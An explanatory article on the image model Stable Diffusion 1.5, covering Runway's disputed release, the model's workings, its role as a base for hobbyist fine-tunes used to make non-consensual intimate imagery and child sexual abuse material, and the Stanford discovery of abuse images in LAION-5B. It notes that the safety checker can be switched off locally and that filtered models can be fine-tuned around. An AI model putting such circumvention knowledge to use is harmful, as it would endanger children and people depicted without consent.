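# Stable Diffusion 1.5: Runway's disputed release, abusive fine-tunes and removal from Hugging Face

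## Who built Stable Diffusion 1.5 and how Runway came to release it

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an AI model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Runway, a New York company that makes creative software, published it on 20 October 2022 on Hugging Face, a website where people share and download models. Stability AI, the London start-up that had paid for the computing, was holding this version back. It asked Hugging Face to take the model down, then withdrew the request within about a day. Hobbyists soon commonly used 1.5 as the base for their own modified models, and some of them built models to sexualise real people and children. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found child sexual abuse material in the dataset used to train it. The model disappeared from Runway's Hugging Face page in August 2024, though copies stayed available elsewhere.

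Runway uploaded a file of Stable Diffusion 1.5's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The dispute over this one upload mattered because anyone with the file can run and alter the model without involving its maker.

### The makers

The technique behind Stable Diffusion came from CompVis, Björn Ommer's computer vision group, which worked first at Heidelberg and then at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described it that December in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Robin Rombach and Ommer belonged to CompVis, while Patrick Esser, another of the five authors, worked at Runway. CompVis put code and trained weights online the day after the paper appeared.

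Stability had no responsibility for that first model, as both sides accepted when the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability in London. The High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) is the most careful public account of who did what. Stability became involved in 2022, when Emad Mostaque, its founder and chief executive, agreed to let Rombach and another CompVis researcher use a cluster of processors that Stability had from Amazon. The training images came through LAION, a non-profit registered in Hamburg, whose LAION-5B dataset is an index of about 5.85 billion links to web images with their captions.

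In August 2022, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited Esser and Rombach with leading the work, with support from LAION, the research collective EleutherAI and Stability's own team. Versions 1.1 to 1.4 went public on CompVis's pages on or around 22 August.

The credit was in dispute within a year. Ommer told Forbes in June 2023 that Stability "jumped on this wagon only later on", according to PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023). Mostaque replied that Stability had repeatedly described itself as a collaborator. Messages in the Getty case partly support both men. In June 2022 Mostaque wrote to Amazon about a model "we are training", with a link to code in Esser's GitHub account, and described the CompVis team as "part of team stability now". The judge took this as the way collaborators talk. She found that Stability had funded, assisted and publicised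 version 1, but had not itself published the weights on CompVis's pages. Fortune (2024) later called Stability the "driving force" behind Stable Diffusion, which is fair for the money and publicity, though the researchers invented it.

On 8 August 2022 Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, pointed out in a message that the open model and Stability's filtered service were about to share a name. If someone made "horrible things" with the open one, he wrote, the two might be "hard to disentangle". He suggested another name for the academic release, but both kept the name Stable Diffusion.

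### How the model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the software adds a random amount of noise to a real picture, and the network predicts that noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at a time, over dozens of steps or more. Until 2021 researchers mostly did this on the pixels themselves, which took a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues estimated that training the strongest such models took 150 to 1,000 days on one V100 graphics processor, and that making 50,000 sample images took about five days on a newer A100.

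They compressed the picture first, because most of the data in a digital image records detail that the eye barely registers, and running the noise-removal network over all of it would waste computation. A separate network, the autoencoder, shrinks the picture to a small array called the latent. All the noise removal happens on the latent, and the autoencoder's decoder then turns the result back into a picture in a single pass.

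Stable Diffusion's autoencoder divides an image's height and width by eight and keeps four numbers at each position. A 512×512 colour image holds 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values. Its latent holds 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. This compression is the main reason the model runs on home computers. Stability AI advertised that it needed less than 10 GB of video memory and took a few seconds per image.

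The quantity that training minimises is the average squared error in the noise prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here ε is the noise, z_t is the latent after t steps of added noise, c is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the network's prediction. A fixed text encoder called CLIP turns the caption into numbers, which the network uses in "cross-attention" layers to weigh each word's relevance to each part of the picture.

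A network trained only in this way tends to follow its captions loosely. The remedy came from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At every step the software runs the network twice, once with the caption and once with a blank, and then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. In the notation of *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), lightly simplified:

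$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty caption and s for the guidance scale. At s = 1 the empty-caption predictions cancel, leaving only the prediction made with the caption. Suppose that for one of the 16,384 values the network predicts 0.20 without the caption and 0.30 with it. A scale of 7 then gives 0.20 + 7 × 0.10 = 0.90, which multiplies the caption's effect by seven. Raising the scale also makes the pictures for a given caption more alike.

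This works only if the network has learned to predict noise without a caption. Ho and Salimans therefore blanked out captions at random during training, and the makers of Stable Diffusion did the same with 10% of theirs.

### Version 1.5 is the recipe for 1.4, run for longer

Rombach and Esser recorded the training history in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the technical description that accompanies the weights.

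| Version | Starts from | Training steps added | Images (all subsets of LAION-5B) | Captions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | nothing | 237,000 at 256×256, then 194,000 at 512×512 | English captions, then high-resolution | not listed |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 515,000 | "improved aesthetics" | not listed |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 195,000 | "improved aesthetics" | 10% |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 225,000 | "aesthetics v2 5+" | 10% |
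| 1.5 | 1.2 | 595,000 | "aesthetics v2 5+" | 10% |

The "aesthetic" subsets hold pictures that another model had scored highly for beauty, on the strength of ratings from Stable Diffusion's early testers.

Versions 1.4 and 1.5 both start from 1.2, although the numbering suggests that 1.5 builds on 1.4. They were trained on the same images with the same share of captions dropped. The listed difference is that 1.5 was trained for 595,000 steps, about 2.6 times as many as the 225,000 for 1.4. At the model card's batch size of 2,048 images per step, that is roughly 1.2 billion images for 1.5 and 460 million for 1.4, counting repeats. Version 1.4, which had been public since August, could therefore very probably depict whatever 1.5 could, though perhaps less well.

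The card puts the computing for version 1 at 150,000 hours on A100 processors but doesn't break that total down by version. Mostaque gave the same total in October 2022 and priced it at 4 dollars an hour, or 600,000 dollars in all.

### The licence and the safety checker

CompVis released version 1 under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, as long as they avoid a list of harmful uses. Stability AI (2023), in a submission to a hearing of the US House of Representatives, summarised these as "unlawful, exploitative, or misleading use". The copyright line reads "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors", so Stability is an owner only if it counts among the contributors. The researchers may have preferred a licence without use restrictions. Mostaque told colleagues in July 2022 that Esser and Rombach "would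 like to release as Apache", an ordinary software licence that has none.

Hugging Face's model card adds examples of misuse, such as impersonating people without their consent and generating sexual content "without consent of the people who might see it". It also warns that LAION-5B contains adult material and that the model is unfit for products without extra safety measures.

The model came with a safety checker, a separate filter that compares each finished picture with a fixed list of sexual concepts. Each concept has a threshold that the developers set by hand, and the filter blanks any picture that scores too high. The developers kept the list hidden to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. But the checker leaves the model's weights unchanged, so someone who has the model at home can run it without the checker.

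### Ten days in October

On 10 October 2022 Mostaque took questions from Stable Diffusion users, who first asked when 1.5 would come out. Bryce Drennan, of the image-generation project imaginAIry, edited the project's transcript, *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*.

Mostaque gave two reasons for the wait. The developers had asked for more time because of "edge cases of danger", and he said he had not pushed them much. Lawyers were also still working on transferring control of the model's repository from CompVis, which had until then made its own decisions, to Stability or possibly an independent charity. He believed they were nearly done. He also said that Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, was "directly attacking us" and wanted the government to class the technology as dual-use, meaning that it has both military and civilian applications. He said the new model "isn't that big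 an improvement over 1.4".

Some of Mostaque's other answers were hard to reconcile with holding the model back. When someone asked what would keep Stability from becoming closed as OpenAI had, he said the researchers' contracts allowed them to release any model they worked on, and added, "So legally, we can't stop them." On censorship, he said these models are easy to train, so people can put back whatever a dataset leaves out.

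Runway published 1.5 ten days later. The upload does not seem to have been secret, since Hugging Face's *Commit History* (2022) for the page shows that one of the company's own staff created the model card on 20 October and revised it several times that day.

In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, julien-c then wrote on behalf of Hugging Face that Stability had asked for a takedown and was calling the release "a leak of their IP" (intellectual property). Hugging Face was still awaiting a formal legal request and did not know of any agreement between Stability and Runway. It marked the model as disputed, reserved the right to disable the page and invited both companies to explain their positions publicly.

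Only Runway did so in the thread. Cristóbal Valenzuela, its chief executive, described 1.5 as a continuation of the latent diffusion work, named Esser and Rombach as the developers, and cited the open licence. He wrote that there had been "no breach of IP" and thanked Stability for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". Some onlookers enjoyed the thanks as a jab, but similar wording was already on CompVis's GitHub page, which thanked Stability for a "generous compute donation".

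Stability's lawyers then told Hugging Face that they were withdrawing the request, and the weights stayed up. julien-c closed the thread with a note that reported the withdrawal but gave no reason.

### Whether Runway had the right

Runway's defenders cited the licence, which irrevocably lets people distribute derivatives. It defines a derivative to include any model "created or initialized by transfer of patterns of the weights", which plainly covers 1.5, since 1.5 began as 1.2. The clauses that one commenter pasted into the thread let people make and share derivatives of 1.2, but they do not clearly let people publish somebody else's unreleased derivative. The commenter therefore went too far in concluding that nobody could steal such a model. If Stability alone had made 1.5, the licence would have been a weak defence.

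So much depends on who developed 1.5, and Runway has a stronger case on this point. Hugging Face's model card lists two developers, Rombach and Esser, and Esser worked at Runway. But Rombach joined Stability as head of research at some point that autumn, and the public record does not show whether he worked on 1.5 before or after joining, or whether he agreed to the upload.

Mostaque's remark about contracts gives Runway only limited support. He was talking about Stability's research team, and nothing public suggests that Esser had a Stability contract. The remark also comes from Drennan's condensed version of the session, so its exact wording may not be reliable. Still, it makes Stability's complaint of a leak awkward, because Mostaque had told users ten days earlier that the company could not legally stop its developers from releasing their models.

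The agreement under which Stability supplied the computing matters more, but neither party has published it. In the Getty case, Stability argued that its support had been speculative, with "no indication that anything came in return for it other than goodwill". This claim warrants some caution, because Stability was defending itself over versions 1.1 to 1.4 and stood to gain by looking uninvolved. But if the same terms covered 1.5, "donation" was the right word, because Stability had paid for the processors without buying any rights in the model.

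Stability's better complaint was about conduct. Partners who have agreed to wait should not publish on their own, especially when a legislator is asking for controls and the public associates the product's name with the other partner. This complaint holds only if Runway had agreed to wait, and there is no public evidence that it did. Mostaque spoke of "the developers" and did not name Runway. By his own account, the transfer of control was still unfinished on 10 October, which weakens any claim that Stability already had the final say.

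The safety case for delaying 1.5 was also weak. People had already downloaded 1.4, so more time would have helped only if Stability had used it to change the model. Stability did that in November with version 2.0, which it trained from scratch on data filtered to remove sexual content. The 2.0 licence names Stability as a copyright owner, and Brooks (2023), testifying for Stability before a US Senate subcommittee, said that the company "took over the exclusive development of Stable Diffusion" in 2022. Most likely, control passed to Stability between the first series and 2.0, and 1.5 came out during that transition.

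The published evidence on ownership therefore leans towards Runway, but no public document establishes whether Stability ever consented to the release. Stability's withdrawal of its takedown request did not amount to consent, because the company may have found its legal position weak or disliked the publicity. In 2024 Stability said that it had not released 1.5, and its *Stable Safety* page distinguishes the versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI".

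Two lawsuits touched on the question. The order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024) records that a group of artists divided their copyright claims the same way. They accuse Runway of training and distributing 1.5, and Stability of doing so with 2.0 and a later model, XL. The court has yet to test those allegations. In London, Getty dropped 1.5 from its case, so the High Court made no finding about the version and only called it "unofficial" in passing.

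## How the model became a base for fine-tunes, including abusive ones

While the companies disagreed over who owned Stable Diffusion 1.5, hobbyists were downloading it and training it further. A general model adapted in this way is called a base model, and a version trained further on a smaller, chosen set of images is called a fine-tune. Many fine-tunes of 1.5 just draw in a certain style, but others produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or sexual images of real people without their consent, known as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

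### Why hobbyists settled on 1.5

Free weights and modest hardware needs helped 1.5 become a base for fine-tunes, though 1.4 had already offered both. The tools also improved quickly around the same time. DreamBooth, a method released in September 2022, let people teach a model to draw a particular person or object from a few pictures. Free programs with graphical interfaces then meant that users didn't have to write code.

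Civitai, a website for sharing image models, opened in November 2022, a month after Runway published 1.5. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) uses the site's public records to measure its growth. Users posted about 27,000 images in January 2023 and 5.5 million in December 2024. The share that Civitai rated above its mildest level rose from 41% to 80%, though this share includes some pictures that are only suggestive. By 19 January 2025 the site listed 231,252 models, of which 9,948 could make pictures on their own and 221,304 were add-ons that need a base model.

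Add-ons kept people using 1.5 because those made for it work only with 1.5 and its close relatives. Each new upload made 1.5 a little more useful and gave other hobbyists a reason to build for it too. This probably mattered more than image quality, since Mostaque himself had said that 1.5 wasn't much of an improvement over 1.4.

### How LoRA keeps add-ons small

The usual kind of add-on is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A neural network consists largely of matrices, which are grids of learned numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and learns a separate correction, which Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, write as:

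$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than d or k. The values entering the layer pass first through A, which reduces them to r values, and then through B, which expands them to d values. The correction can therefore change the layer in only r independent ways, but that is enough to teach the model one style or one face.

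According to *oboro* (2025), a paper on a later image model, the text encoder in 1.5 turns captions into lists of 768 numbers. A layer that turns 768 numbers into 768 others has a matrix W with 768 × 768 = 589,824 values. At rank 32, B and A together hold 768 × 32 + 32 × 768 = 49,152 values, a twelfth as many.

A LoRA file is much smaller than the whole model, partly because LoRA in practice changes only the attention layers. Yuan and colleagues put a rank-32 LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at about 25 MB, against about 5 GB for the full model. A hobbyist can therefore share just the LoRA file and assume that other users already have the base model.

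People can also load several LoRAs at once, for example one for a style and another for a character. This makes moderation harder, because checking add-ons one at a time on a website cannot reveal what a user will combine with a real person's likeness on their own computer.

### Version 2.0 and the users who stayed behind

Stability used LAION's filter to remove adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was released a month after Runway's upload. Mostaque told users that an open model should not be able to depict both children and explicit content, because people could then combine the two. He was right that diffusion models can combine things they learned from separate pictures, so a model might produce abuse images without having seen one in training.

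Many hobbyists disliked Stable Diffusion 2.0. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who called it "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content" (NSFW, "not safe for work", means explicit material). Another wrote that people had abandoned it because it could not make explicit images. These are a few selected posts, not a survey, but the counts below show that few people built on 2.0.

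The first user missed celebrities and artists as well as nudity. Stability had also trained 2.0 from scratch, so add-ons made for 1.x did not work with it. Anyone who switched lost a growing library of add-ons and got a model that drew fewer of the things they wanted.

Stability's next major release, SDXL in July 2023, was much more popular with hobbyists. Kamachee and colleagues think Stability had gone back to training on explicit images. They infer this from how people used SDXL, because its technical report gives no details about it.

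### How much of Civitai ran on 1.5

In early 2023, most models on Civitai were probably built on 1.5, because the main alternatives were older 1.x versions and the unpopular 2.x. The evidence for later periods is weaker. Yuan and colleagues examined the records of 100,200 LoRAs on Civitai and found that 1.5 was the most common base. They call it "dominant" but give no percentage in the text, so it may not have accounted for more than half.

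Figures from Kamachee and colleagues imply that Civitai had about 113,000 models for the whole 1.x series, a little under half of the 231,252 models that Wagner and Cetinic counted in January 2025. The comparison is inconclusive because the counts come from different dates and may define a model differently. Still, it suggests that by 2025 Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the base for more Civitai models than any other, though not for most of them.

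Older add-ons for Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed popular for longer. At least 22 of the 30 most-downloaded add-ons in Wagner and Cetinic's data list 1.5 as their base, although download totals since 2022 favour earlier releases.

Newer bases have since overtaken it, at least among harmful models. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight model-sharing sites for models advertised for purposes that the sites' own rules prohibit or restrict. By the end of May 2026 they had found 22,135 that named a base:

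| Base | Harmful models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrious | 7,917 | 36% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x together | 4,812 | 22% |
| Pony | 4,779 | 22% |
| All others | 4,627 | 21% |

Illustrious and Pony are fine-tunes of SDXL that became bases for other fine-tunes. The count includes copies on different sites as separate models, and its definition of harm is broad enough to include copyright infringement. It is not a breakdown of Civitai as a whole.

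### What people built

The largest body of evidence concerns deepfakes, meaning realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Uploaders applied the tag loosely, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975.

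These totals cover several base models, not 1.5 alone. The researchers also searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with names that included Stable Diffusion or Flux, an open model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They discarded models with few downloads and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. Of these, 2,083 depicted real people, and 96% of those depicted women.

Stable Diffusion was only part of the problem. Deepfakes made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion models (810 of 10,991, across all versions) and 29% of the Flux models (1,271 of 4,358). Hawkins and colleagues credit newer designs such as Flux's with making LoRA more practical. That can only partly explain the difference, because people also made huge numbers of LoRAs for 1.5, which has an older design.

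A model of a real person may be used only for nonsexual images. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models carried a sexually suggestive tag, and very few carried an explicit one. But Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason not to disclose such uses. Because nobody can observe what people generate on their own computers, the number of these models used for NCII is unknown, though it is surely higher than the number tagged as explicit.

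Wagner and Cetinic reached almost the same total with a different method, counting the add-ons that carried Civitai's own marker for real people. They found 33,804, about 15% of all add-ons on the site. The agreement is reassuring, but both studies depend on labels in Civitai's records and would miss any model that nobody had labelled.

Evidence on child abuse is harder to gather than model listings because researchers cannot lawfully collect the images. In June 2023, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff reported in *Generative ML and CSAM* that offenders were using the open-source models and techniques behind realistic adult content to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They expected images indistinguishable from photographs to become common very soon. The paper was a joint work by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse.

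The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, reported in October 2023 that it had counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. These counts don't show how many of the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

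In 2024, Thorn found that offenders on dark-web forums still used models based on 1.5 more than any others to make AI-generated CSAM. This is the most damaging evidence about 1.5 in particular, because it concerns what offenders use rather than what websites host. However, the finding does not show how much more they used these models than others, and it predates much of the shift to newer base models.

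The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, Kamachee and colleagues note. These figures are larger but less specific, since they cover every AI tool and include material other than images, such as guides to grooming children.

### Whether filtering made a difference

Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers could have foreseen much of this abuse and made it harder. They attribute most of the harm to a few models whose developers trained them on web data that included pornography, released the weights openly, and relied on weak safeguards such as a safety checker that users could switch off. Their main evidence is a comparison of three generations of Stable Diffusion on Civitai. The last two columns below are calculated from their published ratios of explicit to other models.

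| Series | Hits for explicit searches | Models tagged explicit | Implied models of all kinds | Implied explicit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (unfiltered) | at least 179,345 | 37,075 | about 113,000 | 33% |
| 2.x (filtered) | 128 | 186 | about 1,100 | 17% |
| SDXL (filtering unclear) | over 300,000 | 19,015 | about 47,000 | 41% |

The search hits are the most striking numbers but also the weakest. They add up three searches, so one picture can be counted three times. Civitai displayed at most 100,000 results per search, so the totals for 1.x and SDXL are minimums and can't be properly compared. The hits also include only pictures that people posted publicly. Most explicit pictures are not abusive, but the researchers used explicit content as a stand-in for NCII because searching for NCII itself would have been unethical and possibly illegal.

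Hobbyists made about 200 times fewer explicit models for Stable Diffusion 2.x than for 1.x, but they also made about 100 times fewer models overall. The explicit share fell only by half, from 33% to 17%. Nearly all of the gap therefore exists because hobbyists made so few 2.x models of any kind.

The unpopularity of 2.0 doesn't refute the argument, since people may have left because the filtering kept it from drawing nudity. But they had other reasons to leave, such as its trouble with celebrities and artists' styles and the loss of their add-ons, and these numbers don't show how much each reason mattered. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in design and taste may have contributed.

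The paper also credits Stability with releasing all the 1.x models, which is wrong for 1.5, released by Runway, and doubtful for the versions on CompVis's pages. The error matters because the paper is about how companies' choices shape misuse. Its general point about those choices still holds, but most of the responsibility for publishing 1.5 belongs to Runway.

The opposing view is that hobbyists would have added explicit content to any open model. Mostaque had told users much the same before 1.5 came out. Kamachee and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning can always make a filtered model produce explicit images, and the 186 explicit models for 2.x suggest that some people did this. Pony and Illustrious also show that hobbyists will retrain a base model extensively when they like it enough.

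Nobody has observed a filtered model without an unfiltered rival. Hobbyists who wanted explicit images in late 2022 did not need to modify 2.0, because they could download 1.4 or 1.5 for free. If 2.0 had been the only open model of its quality, they might well have modified it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that filtering sends people to another model, but poor evidence of how much abuse filtering would prevent if every developer did it.

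Kamachee and colleagues reply that safeguards need not be perfect, since small obstacles deter casual users. They point to online piracy, where one review concluded that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. The analogy is fairly persuasive for teenagers who make fake nudes of classmates, since these teenagers often have little skill or patience. It is much less persuasive for committed offenders on dark-web forums, who had kept their copies of 1.5 and, according to Thorn, were still using models derived from it two years after Stability released a filtered successor.

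## Child abuse images in the training data: the Stanford finding of December 2023

LAION-5B, the index that supplied the training images for Stable Diffusion 1.5, contained links to real child sexual abuse material. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, found them in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). People had suspected for years that the index held such links, but nobody had tried to count them.

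### What LAION-5B contained and what its makers knew

Each of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion entries gives a picture's web address, caption, dimensions and a few automatic estimates, such as how likely the picture is to be explicit. LAION took the addresses from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The captions are the short descriptions that websites attach to pictures for people who can't see them. LAION then used software to discard entries whose caption didn't fit the picture. The dataset doesn't include the pictures themselves, so a developer has to download them from their original addresses to train a model, as Thiel explained to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

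LAION distributed links to images, and the developers who downloaded those images possessed them. Thiel concluded that anyone who had downloaded the images in LAION-5B, even in late 2023, had thousands of illegal ones.

LAION tried to filter the index with software that estimated whether each picture was explicit and used keywords to look for sexual content involving minors. LAION called these filters "rigorous" in *Safety Review for LAION 5B* (2023), a statement published the day before Thiel's report. Thiel thought some of the keywords made little sense. He told Hendrix that with help from a child safety organisation, LAION could have screened out every known abuse image while compiling the index. LAION also left most explicit pictures in, with a score attached, so each developer had to decide whether to use them. According to Thiel, the developers of the first Stable Diffusion models used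 them.

In 2021 LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in a public chat that the organization had tried to remove illegal images but "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, told Bloomberg in 2023 that he knew of no such material but had not reviewed the data in great depth.

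At least one specific warning came in August 2022, when someone reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, which hosted a copy of the index. Seven months later, one of LAION-5B's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, found the exchange and criticised the delay. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, replied to his posts that people had spent a lot of time looking for abuse material and had found none.

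That was less reassuring than it sounds, because hardly anyone could lawfully look for such images. In the United States, searching for or viewing them is a crime, even for research.

LAION had recommended the dataset for academic research only, but the makers of Stable Diffusion licensed their model for commercial use too.

### Counting images that nobody at Stanford could view

Thiel began work around September 2023, after a tip from Champandard. His team relied on hash matching, which compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so nobody has to look at the picture. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service did most of the matching. The team also used similarity measures and an image classifier from Thorn to find more candidates. It sent these to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images and could confirm or reject them. The Stanford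 Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers viewed no abuse images and reported the matches so that the originals could be removed.

The Stanford researchers found 3,226 entries in the training data that they suspected were child abuse images, and outside bodies verified 1,008 of them. Suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million of the total, and verified entries about one in 5.8 million.

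David (2023), in *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset*, reported a different figure in The Verge, at least 1,679 illegal images in LAION-5B, and other outlets repeated it. The source of this number is unclear, but it may be a draft or a partial count. 404 Media, which saw the study before publication, gives both 3,226 and "at least 2,000" for the suspected entries, and Stanford's catalogue lists several changes to the report in the week after it came out. The safest summary is 3,226 suspected and 1,008 verified.

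Thiel called the result a significant undercount. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team checked about 32 million entries, roughly half a percent of the index. It picked the entries that seemed most likely to be illegal, so multiplying the result by 200 would give a badly wrong estimate for the whole index. But the team could still have missed images, because the selection depended on LAION's imperfect estimates of what was explicit and the lists of known abuse images are incomplete.

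About 30% of the links the team checked were dead. If the dead links had led to abuse images as often as the live ones, the true total would be about 1.4 times (1 ÷ 0.7) what the team found. Thiel expected abuse images to disappear faster than other pictures, and his "gut feeling" was that the real number was two to five times what he had found.

When LAION checked the index again in 2024, it found 2,236 links that matched its partners' lists of known or suspected child abuse material, including the 1,008 verified at Stanford. In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) calls this number a "strict upper bound" and says it refutes claims of many thousands.

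LAION's figure is an upper bound only in a narrow sense. LAION used exact fingerprints, which stop matching if anyone resizes a picture or changes a single pixel, and the lists of fingerprints omit images that child protection groups have never seen. About 1,400 of the 3,114 fingerprints that Thiel supplied matched nothing in LAION's records. If those came from his search of the index, as seems likely, the method missed many images.

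LAION also points out that many of the 2,236 links are probably dead. This matters to people who download the index now, but it doesn't rule out that Stable Diffusion was trained on the linked images, because a link dead in 2024 may have worked when the developers collected their pictures in 2022.

### How many of the images reached Stable Diffusion 1.5

Nobody has published a count of the abuse images in the training data for 1.5, which used only parts of LAION-5B. A rough estimate is possible for the earliest stage of training, which used pictures with English captions. In the English part of the index, LAION found 788 matches with Stanford's fingerprints, 459 with the Canadian centre's and 10 with the Internet Watch Foundation's. These lists overlap, so the number of different links is between 788 and 1,257.

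Tech Policy Press puts the collection behind Stable Diffusion at 2.3 billion links. The first stage of training ran for 237,000 steps of 2,048 pictures each, or about 485 million pictures. If the software drew evenly from the English part without repeats, it would have used about a fifth of the pictures there, including roughly 165 to 265 of the matched ones.

This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Some links had probably died before anyone downloaded the pictures, which would lower the total, while unknown abuse images would raise it. The later training stages used pictures chosen for high resolution or beauty, and there are no counts of abuse images in those selections. Still, a total of zero would be surprising. Stability declined to tell The Register whether any of the material had reached its models.

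### Whether the images made a difference

A model might produce child abuse images because it learned from real ones, or because it combined adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children, as Mostaque had warned. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) report in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* that anti-abuse researchers thought the second explanation was the only one until Thiel's report.

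Thiel was more careful than some coverage, which treated the finding as proof that real abuse images had given the models this ability. In passages that 404 Media quoted from the report, he wrote that the number of images did not necessarily mean that they "drastically" influenced the output beyond what the models could produce by combining concepts, though they probably had some influence. He worried more about duplicate images, which could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim.

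The model's ability to generate abuse images probably came mostly from combining what it had learned from pornography with what it had learned from ordinary pictures of children. When LAION later made a version of the index without most of its explicit pictures, it removed 176 million entries, or about 55,000 for every suspected abuse entry that Thiel had found. A model trained on that much pornography and on ordinary pictures of children could very likely combine the two even if someone had removed every abuse image first. But raw counts can mislead, since a network may learn more from one picture repeated many times than from many different ones.

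No laboratory could lawfully run the obvious experiment, which would be to deliberately train the same model with and without the abuse images and compare the results.

Thorn distinguishes between two risks, abuse images in the original training data and later fine-tuning by offenders. Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, which presents Thorn's analysis, gives 1.5 as an example of a model open to both, even though its builders meant well. Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's director of data science, told O'Brien and Hadero that developers should keep abuse images out of their datasets. She also wanted platforms to fingerprint abusive models, as they already do with images, so they could recognise and remove copies.

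Removing known abuse images is therefore necessary but has a limited effect. It is worth doing for the victims' sake, whatever it does to the model's output. But to prevent the model from combining adult content with images of children, a developer also has to remove one or the other from the training data. Thiel suggested both options.

In a 2026 study, Ana-Maria Cretu and her colleagues tested removing images of children from the training data. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a summary from CISPA, the German research centre where Cretu works, reports that this gives limited protection and that people can get around it. Filtering out adult content, as Stability did for version 2.0, probably gives more protection, though fine-tuning can undo it.

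### Whether a model contains the pictures it learned from

If a company has used illegal material to train a model, "is the model itself illegal?" asked Lloyd Richardson, director of information technology at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, in Forbes' *Stable Diffusion 1.5 Was Trained On Illegal Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023).

The standard file for 1.5 is about 4.3 GB, or roughly two bytes for each of the 2.3 billion training pictures. The model can't store them all, but it may have memorised a few. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Google, and colleagues tested the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training data of an early Stable Diffusion model, and got it to produce near-identical copies of about a hundred. Most of those had appeared in the data more than a hundred times.

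Memorisation in Stable Diffusion therefore seems to be rare and to depend on heavy repetition. Thiel found repeated copies of abuse images, but there is no public evidence that 1.5 memorised any of them, and checking would mean trying to generate them.

A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist, and James Grimmelmann, a law professor, argued in 2024 that a model contains a copy of a work, for the purposes of US copyright law, if someone can extract a near-exact copy from it, even though nobody can point to the work among the model's weights. This seems right for pictures that a model has memorised, but it would not make the model a copy of everything in its training data.

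Ritwik Gupta, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a similar argument about abuse images in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* (2024). He thinks that a model's weights may amount to reproductions of memorised images, but concludes that current US law probably does not cover them, because it prohibits a "visual depiction" and a list of numbers isn't one. He wants Congress to change the law.

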